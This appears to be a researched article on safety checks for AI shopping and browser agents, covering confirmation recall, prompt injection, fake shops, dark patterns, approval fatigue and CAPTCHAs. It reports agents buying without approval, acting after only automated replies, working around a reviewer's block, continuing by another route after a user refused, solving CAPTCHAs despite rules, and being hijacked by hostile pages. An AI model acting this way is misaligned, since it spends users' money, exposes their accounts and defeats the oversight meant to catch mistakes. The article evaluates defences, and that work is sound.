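| 98% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

An agent that asks before such actions 99.9% of the time still has a 63% chance of failing to ask at least once in a thousand actions. A company with millions of customers will reach a thousand orders very quickly, though a single customer is unlikely to.

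If a household had an agent place one grocery order a week, Sol's score of 0.98 for financial transactions would mean a 65% chance of at least one unapproved order in a year. With a score of 1.00, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 23%, because OpenAI rounds to two decimals and 1.00 includes anything from 0.995 upwards. ChatGPT agent's Plus subscribers had 40 requests a month, according to OpenAI's help page. If each request needed one ordinary confirmation, an agent with a recall of 91% would fail to ask between three and four times a month.

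Most of these failures to ask would do no harm, because the agent would usually be about to do what the user wanted. They matter when the agent has made a mistake, because the user has no chance to catch it before the agent acts.

Assuming that misses are independent is also too simple. Suppose the model never detects the order button at one shop but always pauses for confirmation elsewhere. If 8% of orders go through that shop, recall is 92%, but every miss falls on that shop's customers, and most people never see one. When misses cluster like this, the average number stays the same, but the chance of at least one miss in five orders lies between 8% and 34%.

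Long sessions may have the opposite effect. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, and then a final task, often changing the agent's permissions along the way without saying so. The agent moderately exceeded its permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% of runs with ten. If every task carried the same independent risk, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would have raised the rate only to about 14%. The difference might be chance, and OpenAI counted actions beyond the agent's permission, not times it failed to ask. Still, an agent could plausibly lose track of what the user has approved as a session gets longer.

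In another test, OpenAI revoked or changed a permission in the middle of a task. The agent, Dots, adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases. It did better when the change was explicit, adapting correctly in all 17 of those cases. By the same reasoning as before, its true failure rate on explicit changes could still be as high as 16%.

### Whether the agent waits for the answer

Recall counts whether an agent asked, even if it didn't wait for an answer. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT agent could sometimes ask for feedback and go ahead without a reply, but certain tasks, such as checking out the items in a shopping cart, needed the user's input. The agent may have continued only after questions about details, like which of two delivery slots the user prefers, and not after a request to approve a payment, but the entry doesn't make this clear.

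The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw the problem more directly in GPT-6 Astra. It put the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which some available actions were outside the permitted scope. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but that in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A recall test would still credit the model for asking in such cases.

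The exercises are weak evidence about shopping because they were much harder and stranger than a grocery order. Astra also often considered that they might be simulated, which could have made it more willing to continue. Still, they show that a capable model can ask for permission, not receive it, and act anyway.

An agent can also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with a separate reviewing model that can block an action and tell the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not test how the models respond when a user refuses a purchase, and they may comply with a person more often than with an automatic reviewer.

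For dots, OpenAI measured how many forbidden actions the reviewer caught, using 30 examples for each kind of risk, including spending money without sufficient approval. It also measured how many of 5,000 ordinary requests from employees the reviewer wrongly blocked. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action, which is when the agent most needs a second check. An application can enforce a pause more easily than this kind of judgment, because it can hold the order until the user presses a button.

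## Late 2025: browser agents and hostile web pages

OpenAI's recall scores mostly cover ordinary tasks, where the main danger is that the model misjudges a step. During 2025, several companies put agents into browsers on users' own computers, where users are already logged in to their accounts and criminals run some of the pages an agent may visit. Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas. Anthropic built an extension, Claude in Chrome, and Google added its Gemini model to Chrome.

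### Two stop points that may never arise

A new Operator customer had to sign in to a shop before the agent could use her account there, so the agent had to hand over control at least once. An agent in her own browser can skip this. Anthropic says Claude in Chrome works "using your existing logins", and the browser or the shop may also have her card and address on file. If she has bought groceries from the shop before, the agent doesn't need to hand over control for her to log in or enter her card details. The main stop left before the money is spent is the confirmation at the order button, which failed when Operator bought the eggs.

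When an agent is signed in to several sites, a mistake on one can also reach the others. Browsers normally apply the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data. The policy doesn't restrain an agent, because the agent moves between sites as the user would. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave's testers asked Comet only to summarize a hostile page, but the page got it to open banking portals and fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. A rule about purchases would not have helped, because there was no checkout.

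Perplexity also gave its agent, Comet, more freedom than OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the paper behind the catalogue, reports that Comet runs on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT agent asks for approval before sensitive steps. It also reports research by Perplexity on prompt injection, but no documented safety results for Comet. Amazon had also threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

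### What Claude in Chrome may not do

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from:

- trading stocks or making investment transactions
- bypassing CAPTCHAs
- inputting sensitive data
- gathering or scraping facial images

The rule on sensitive data could cover both passwords and card numbers, but the page doesn't define the term. It also lists "entering sensitive information" among the actions for which Claude asks for confirmation, so it's unclear whether Claude would refuse to enter a card number that a shop requires or ask the user first.

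Purchases are not on this list, although Anthropic says elsewhere that Claude in Chrome cannot make them. On the same page, Anthropic holds users responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them, so it would be unwise to rely on Claude refusing to buy something. Anthropic doesn't explain how it enforces each prohibition. Claude also cannot open adult or known piracy sites, and it asks before visiting financial ones. Anthropic supports the password manager 1Password, which can fill in a login without showing Claude the password.

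Anthropic has meanwhile relaxed its browser extension's default approval setting. In the August 2025 pilot, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, and users controlled which sites it could access. Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode, in which the extension acted without human intervention (Willison, 2025). By 2026, automatic approval was the default in the side panel. Anthropic says its improved defenses against prompt injection made it confident enough to release the extension widely, so its tests of those defenses are important evidence.

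### Why a hostile page threatens a trained limit

A trained pause depends on the model correctly identifying a payment and whether the user has approved it. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes some of the input the model uses for these judgments, and so can remove the pause without changing any software.

The recall scores don't capture this risk well. If an agent asks before 98% of purchases, a customer of honest shops will only occasionally run into the other 2%. But an attacker can look for a page that makes the agent buy without asking and then show that page to everyone.

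An agent's request for confirmation can mislead the user, because the model that writes it may itself have been misled. OpenAI's system card for Operator includes an example of this in an injection it counts as mitigated. The user asks Operator to check her email, and it finds a message with a link to a survey. Operator asks before opening the link, but wrongly tells her that she sent the email and requested the survey. A careful user would notice the mistake, but might agree if she were busy. OpenAI's description of confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers" seems about right.

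Real websites contain such text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, has 32,187 entries with injections observed on live pages between September 2025 and September 2026. The count doesn't measure how often an ordinary shopper would encounter an injection or how many would work.

### OpenAI's results for Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without mitigations, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in its final version, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which its monitor caught. Because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, 23% is not the chance that a new hostile page would succeed.

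The monitor looked better, catching all but one of 77 injection attempts, and the missed attempt did not work on Operator. But its recall had been only 79% after testers discovered new attacks, before OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day. A monitor can be updated quickly, but it may miss many new attacks until someone reports them.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI measured how often the model resisted attacks in its visual browser, the one that works from screenshots.

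| Attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but slightly worse on both sets of data theft scenarios, failing 22% and 33% of them. These scores are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it, and the scenarios came from people deliberately trying to break it. The last row matters most for a browser agent, because an agent can fetch much more data from a browser that is signed in to the user's accounts.

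The source of the attacks may also affect the score. On computer-generated examples in a text-based browser, ChatGPT agent ignored 99.5% of irrelevant instructions and theft attempts. The two browsers differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but *BrowseSafe++* also cautions that results on computer-generated injections may not carry over to real websites.

### Anthropic's rates from 2025 to 2026

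Anthropic has published the fullest series of results for a browser agent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 pilot | Claude, autonomous mode | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
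| 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

Willison called the 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". By November the rate was much lower, at 1.4%, and Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, though it cautioned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. In the November test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the rate is the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered.

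The later models resisted every attack in Anthropic's original test, even without added safeguards, so the company replaced it with attacks from professional testers. In November, safeguards had cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 by over 80%. Against the testers' stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that time cut successes by only about 5%. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the safeguards evidently worked much better against the original attacks.

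The same could happen to the 0% for Opus 5. It's a real improvement, since Opus 5 faced the stronger attacks and had an additional classifier that checks its actions, but it only covers attacks Anthropic's testers thought of. Anthropic says all the successful attacks on Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. Its help page gives an even lower rate for Opus 4.8, under 0.08%, but that test used techniques already known to be effective.

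In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 were much more likely to succeed when they could be repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while at least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% in 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker who can keep trying will look for the weaker scenarios.

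In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered these results optimistically in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But if each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

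OpenAI said in an announcement about Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", as quoted in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026). *Building Browser Agents* likewise argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate them, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email and banking. That standard may be too strict, since people accept some risk of fraud whenever they shop online, but it makes the damage from one successful attack as important as the success rate.

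### Fake shops and phishing pages

A scammer doesn't always need prompt injection. If the user asks for a watch and the agent buys one from a fake shop, the agent has followed her instructions, and there may be no hidden text to detect.

For *Scamlexity* (2025), the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused, and in others it paused and asked the user to complete the checkout. But sometimes it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio doesn't say how many runs it made, so the results don't give a failure rate. They do show that Comet had some kind of pause at checkout, despite the Index's description, and that the pause was unreliable.

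The test was somewhat unfair to Comet, because the user had already landed on the fake site and told the agent to buy there. Someone already fooled by the site might have paid without an agent too. But asking for confirmation would at least have given the user another chance to look at the shop before paying.

In Guardio's other test, Comet handled an email supposedly from a manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It followed the link to a real phishing page, asked the user to enter her login details and helped fill in the form. Comet returned control to the user for her password, as it would in a proper takeover, but it had brought her to the phishing page and treated it as genuine, so the handover made the theft easier. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* mentions a later Guardio test in which Comet fell for a phishing scam in under four minutes.

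The company behind 1Password ran a larger test, described in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026). Eight models each went through 30 workplace scenarios three times, with simulated email, web pages and a password vault. Average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and every model made at least one critical mistake in every run. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted the user's card details to a fake shop.

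In the phishing scenario, Opus 4.6 took the user's real password from the vault and submitted it to a fake login page before warning her that the address looked suspicious. A check before each action could have caught this in time.

Meller's team then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, which included examining an address before opening it. All eight scores rose to between 94% and 100%. Critical failures fell by about 97%, although Meller gives two different sets of totals, 65 to 2 and 287 to 10. This is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the same people wrote the advice and designed the test, their company sells a password manager, and Meller doesn't report how often the advice made models raise false alarms about harmless pages. The test also used the models directly, without a real browser or the confirmations that a finished product might add.

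Browsers' existing warnings don't reliably catch these pages. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns about dangerous sites, was active in Comet but did not block Guardio's fake shop, and it had not flagged the phishing page even after the page had been online for several days. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment built from reconstructed scam websites, cites research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, on average four and a half days late.

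### Chrome's checks outside the acting model

Google designed Chrome's agent on the assumption that a hostile page may fool the model that plans the agent's actions. Parker describes several checks around that model, some of which never receive the page's contents.

The User Alignment Critic is the second model that reviews each action. When it rejects an action, it sends the reason to the planning model so the agent can try another approach. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. The review works best against attacks that pull the agent away from its task.

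Google also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. In the full design, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. For a grocery order, the first list might include a recipe site and the second the shop, with the user's bank on neither. A separate function, also shielded from web content, decides which sites are relevant. Even if a hostile page fools the agent completely, the agent should not be able to reach the bank. But if the task involves email, the inbox has to be on a list, and the lists can't prevent a wrong order at the shop. Google initially released a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may act.

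Another fixed rule covers web addresses, because an address can carry private data to the site that receives it. Chrome allows an address written by the model only if it is known and public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a similar check for ChatGPT. If an address is missing from an independent index of public pages, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak data through the address itself. The page at an approved address can still be a scam, and the check doesn't cover what the agent types into a form there.

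The table applies Google's description to two attacks. The entries are inferences from the design, not test results.

| Check | A shop's page tells the agent to open the user's email | The user asks the agent to buy from a fake shop |
|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | Should veto it, because the order doesn't require email | Probably approves, because buying is the user's goal |
| Site limits | Should keep the inbox out of reach | Probably allow the shop, because it is relevant to the task |
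| Injection classifier | May detect the text and block the action | Has nothing to find if the page contains no injection |
| Safe Browsing and scam detection | May not help if the shop is otherwise genuine | May flag the shop, but can miss new ones |
| Confirmation before payment | Does not apply | Gives the user a last chance to notice |

So the design is much stronger against a hijacked agent than against a convincing fake shop, where it relies heavily on the confirmation. Parker promised only that the agent would "try to pause" before a purchase. Berschadski (2026) goes further in *Future Mode Part 2*, telling Google's business customers that Chrome itself enforces the stop and requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, such as making a payment or finalizing a contract. If so, the model can't skip the approval once Chrome has recognized the step. But neither post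 explains how Chrome recognizes the order button on an unfamiliar site.

It's also hard to tell how well this works in practice. Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious flaws, but Parker gives no success rates. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* similarly criticized Google in June 2026 for publishing no research or test results to support its claim that it had trained the model against prompt injection.

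### Gemini's confirmation signal

Developers who build their own agents on Gemini don't automatically get Chrome's protections. Instead, Google's safety system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If the user approves the action, the developer's application carries it out and then reports the approval to Google.

Google lists seven policy categories for these decisions, including payments and retail checkouts, creating accounts, accepting legal terms, and cookie banners, where the user is supposed to take over. CAPTCHAs and logins to existing accounts have no category. They appear in Google's sample instructions, but the model itself has to follow those.

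The signal can catch a step that the acting model treated as routine, but it helps only if the application waits for an answer. In Google's sample code, the function that should ask the user prints a message and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting, and the next lines record that the user approved. The function is obviously a placeholder, and Google tells developers to ask the user. But if a developer copied it unchanged, the agent would display a warning at each stop point and continue without the user's approval.

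Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) notes that the company's terms prohibit developers from bypassing human confirmation where it is required. However, the card allows the confirmation to come from "a developer or user", so the person who approves a purchase may not be the one who pays for it. Customers also have no easy way to check whether an app follows the terms.

The developer also decides whether to screen for prompt injection. Google offers a detector that scans screenshots for hostile instructions and blocks the action if it finds any, but it is off by default. A shopping app built on Gemini can therefore run without it, whereas Chrome checks every page its agent sees.

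## From September 2025: what people do when the agent asks

If a fake shop is convincing, Chrome relies heavily on the user to notice that something is wrong when the agent asks before paying. Operator relied on its customers in the same way for every ordinary order. But the pause doesn't protect a user who approves whatever appears, and a high confirmation recall only means that the agent asked.

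Dark patterns are a good test of how well users can check an agent's work. These interfaces steer people into choices they did not intend, for example with a box the shop has already ticked. Designers make them to fool people, so a user who checks the agent's work may fall for the same trick as the agent.

### Six agents on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. Each site had one dark pattern and an everyday task, such as buying a product or subscribing to a creator. They tested six agents, which were Operator, Anthropic's computer use, and four general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that operated a browser through an open-source tool called Browser Use. Every agent was free to abandon a task, as a person would be.

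Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Anthropic's agent avoided ten, asked about four and fell for two. The four general models never stopped to ask, and all of them left a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information ticked.

When the agents avoided a dark pattern, it was often by luck. No agent identified more than six of the 16 patterns in its written reasoning. GPT-4o got past one emotional sales pitch because it picked the first item with a reasonable price. Agents also didn't always act on the problems they noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway, so a user can't count on an agent to mention everything it notices.

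### People working alone and people overseeing Operator

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues varied the order and didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. The researchers chose Operator, the strongest agent, so that participants overseeing it would not just be correcting obvious mistakes.

Across the 16 designs, people avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time with Operator. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance was higher with Operator in ten, 100% in both conditions in four and lower in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a rate by about nine points.

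The average hides a large difference between the dark patterns that Operator had avoided by itself in the first phase and the five where it had stopped to ask:

| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded options | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
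| Relevant information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

If Operator behaved the same way in both phases, these five are the cases where the outcome depended on how people responded to the pause, and people still went wrong nearly half the time. Some of the overall gain probably came from Operator's own choices rather than from the people watching it.

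The row on registration is the most relevant to signing up. Participants often thought it was normal for a site to require an account, and one explained that some websites require login credentials before you can post. Users who think this way will probably agree when an agent asks whether to create an account, because they believe they have no choice.

Oversight also changed what people looked at. They mostly stepped in at the first surprise, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms, and then often ended the task. This protected them even when they had not recognised the dark pattern. But they reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item or tab the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent chose as it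 did.

One result supports asking for confirmation. When the agent explicitly asked, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action before confirming it.

### What the recordings leave out

The participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, rather than supervising a live agent. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Using recordings meant that everyone saw the same behavior and nobody had to wait for a slow agent, but it also makes the results harder to apply to a real order.

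The participants lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas a real user who stops an order still needs the groceries. They were also on a video call with the researchers, which gave them a good reason to pay attention. Fowler, by contrast, had walked away from his computer by the time Operator bought the eggs. Both differences suggest that real users would catch fewer problems. But an Operator user could take over and untick a box, while the participants could only skip the whole task or let it go ahead. The study is therefore better evidence of what attentive people miss than of how often oversight works at home.

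### The same tricks on real websites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested people and agents on live websites. The benchmark, first released in October 2025, has 313 tasks on 55 sites. A browser extension inserts one of nine types of dark pattern into the page as it loads. The 29 human participants did 10 to 20 tasks each, and 25 of them believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

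Overall, people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Guo and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between people and agents. Four of the nine types matter most at a checkout or sign-up page:

| Type | Example | People avoided | Agents avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | A $99.99-a-year membership selected in advance | 44.1% | 13.3% to 36.7% |
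| Trick wording | A button reading "I do not want no notification" | 46.7% | 34.1% to 52.3% |
| Hidden information | An extra fee that appears only after a click | 17.6% | 8.3% to 14.7% |
| Forced action | A message implying that the user must download the app | 91.7% | 82.9% to 91.7% |

The measure for hidden information is strict, because anyone who never clicked on the text failed. In a real order, the fee might show up again in the total. The high scores for forced action are also weak evidence about account creation, where Tang and colleagues found much lower rates. People are used to closing a pop-up about an app, but also to registering for accounts.

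A person and an agent together are a weaker check than they seem, because the same designs fool both. Of the tasks in which no person and no agent avoided the dark pattern, half involved hidden information, and nearly all the rest involved trick wording or preselection. The participants were young, well educated and regular online shoppers, and earlier research found that older and less educated people are more susceptible.

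SusBench also gives an idea of what happens when the user approves everything. OpenAI's agent, which used the same underlying model as Operator, kept asking for confirmation, and Guo and colleagues had another model say yes to every request for permission. The agent avoided only 24.1% of the preselected options. A careful person might have done better, though Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the requests were about the dark pattern.

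### How often people say yes

The largest published figures on real approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for approval, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. This setting is very different from shopping, since developers may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, mostly about routine commands, while a shopper might see one or two per order.

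A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly careful developer would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Testing whether people still check requests requires including one they should refuse.

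In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something. But more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were not working on real projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

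The wording of the requests probably contributed too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

Users who tire of needless requests can also turn requests off, and may then miss one they needed. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions.

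In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make the automatic check the default in most of its Claude apps, not only for coding. The check blocks actions it classes as risky and allows the rest. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the coding agent overstepping, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. Operator may have made the same mistake when it bought the eggs. Anthropic still recommends careful human review when the stakes are high.

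### Fewer requests, or better ones

Each request uses up some of the user's attention, but she doesn't review actions the agent takes without asking. Figures from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of the trade-off. If the agent asks about everything and the user has become as inattentive as the testers were late in a session, she will catch about 5% of the harmful actions. If it asks about only a third of the harmful actions but she stays as alert as the testers were early on, she will catch a third of 17%, or nearly 6%. Asking less often would then protect her slightly better, provided the agent chose the right actions to ask about and she did pay more attention.

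*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign of that extra attention. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, then saw about 11 requests on average.

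| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about all 18 | Approved when a model chose ten | Approved under the user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The gap between the first two groups may well be due to chance, but the second group was certainly not stricter. Its members approved requests at least as often, even though they spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about eight in the first group. The third group did worst. Most of its members had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved the requests when the agent asked. Yan's figures don't show why, but setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

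The experiment is a limited test of fatigue, because eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to wear anyone out and the groups differed in more than the number of requests. Participants weren't spending their own money, and some may have wanted the insurance, in which case approving it was not a mistake. Still, about a third of the strictest group bought a lounge pass that nobody had asked for, even though the requests described each action in plain language and included the amount.

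The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks along the way, timed to minimize total task time, including corrections. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which cut task time by 13.54% because people found errors before the agent had built on them. But one participant in an earlier part of the study would rather have done the whole task alone than approve each of the agent's steps. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that results were much better when a human worked as an equal partner than under full automation, but that giving the human still more control had diminishing and sometimes negative returns.

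### The case for a rare and specific request

People who favor pauses can reply that most of these experiments tested bad ways of asking for approval. Nobody should expect a developer to study the hundredth command they are asked to approve that day. But a shopper who sees one question per order, with the merchant, the item and the price, has much less to check and more reason to check it.

There is some evidence that people push back more when a decision is larger and comes up less often. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which are larger and less frequent decisions. They may reject a plan simply because they want something different, though, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. The participants who almost always examined Operator's order before confirming it also support this view.

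The most direct test of what a request should contain is an experiment from November 2026. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that actually contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

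| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

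When requests were more informative, people gave far fewer unsafe approvals and only slightly fewer safe ones. Most of the improvement came from simply providing the facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per version, that extra improvement could be due to chance.

For Fowler's eggs, the best kind of request might have shown his instruction to "find" the cheapest eggs next to the $31.43 Instacart charge, fees included, and he would almost certainly have noticed the problem. The figures would have to come from the order itself, because Operator got the total wrong. Hossain and colleagues likewise take the details from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, and check again if they change after the user has approved. The request would also have to list any preselected subscription or add-on, since merchant, item and price alone could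 leave out a membership that renews next year.

However, the experiment tested specific requests, not rare ones. Half the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they would be for someone who orders groceries every week. The better requests also took about twice as long to answer, which is acceptable for one payment but too slow for every cookie banner. Even with the best version, volunteers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan would make accidental approval less likely, but people can scan a finger without reading the screen.

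None of these studies tested the exact case that supporters of pauses have in mind, in which a person spending her own money sees one accurate request per order over several months. The evidence is stronger for putting better information in the request than for expecting people to read a request because it is rare.

A careful user also needs the agent to respect her refusals. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. For a purchase, the application should treat a refusal as covering the order itself, so that the agent can't try to order the same eggs from a different shop.

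## 2025 and 2026: CAPTCHAs and websites that refuse agents

When an agent asks before paying, the user can decide because it's her money, but she can't waive a CAPTCHA, which is there to protect the website.

The agent may also be able to get past a CAPTCHA without the user, because everything it needs is usually on the screen. At a login page, it has to ask for help if it doesn't have the password.

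### What the companies tell their agents to do

OpenAI trained Operator to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, but OpenAI's research post on the model lists responding to CAPTCHA forms among the sensitive actions for which the model "seeks user confirmation". This looser wording would allow the agent to solve the CAPTCHA itself once the user agreed.

Anthropic's rule for Claude in Chrome is firmer. Bypassing CAPTCHAs is on its list of prohibited actions, so the user's approval should make no difference. For other limits that websites set, Anthropic's help page makes users responsible for respecting each site's terms of service, "including any restrictions on automated access". If a shop bans agents in its terms but never displays a CAPTCHA, the user would have to know about the ban and stop Claude herself, and few shoppers will check the terms.

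### Inability or obedience

Shortly after Operator launched in January 2025, a user posted a video in which the agent asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, then solved that one and others itself, according to BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* (2025).

BGR lists "the inability to move past CAPTCHAs without human control" among OpenAI's safety measures, but the video suggests that Operator could get past them. Operator recognised the CAPTCHA and asked for help, as OpenAI had trained it to, but then completed the step itself. This didn't require an exceptionally capable model. Operator's model completed only 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer skills, compared with 72.4% for people.

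One anonymous video can't show how often this happened, or how well Operator would have handled other kinds of CAPTCHA. OpenAI may have strengthened the rule since, as BGR expected. But later models are unlikely to be worse at identifying motorcycles in pictures, so the limit seems to depend mostly on the model following the rule. That makes it about as reliable as the other pauses that depend on training.

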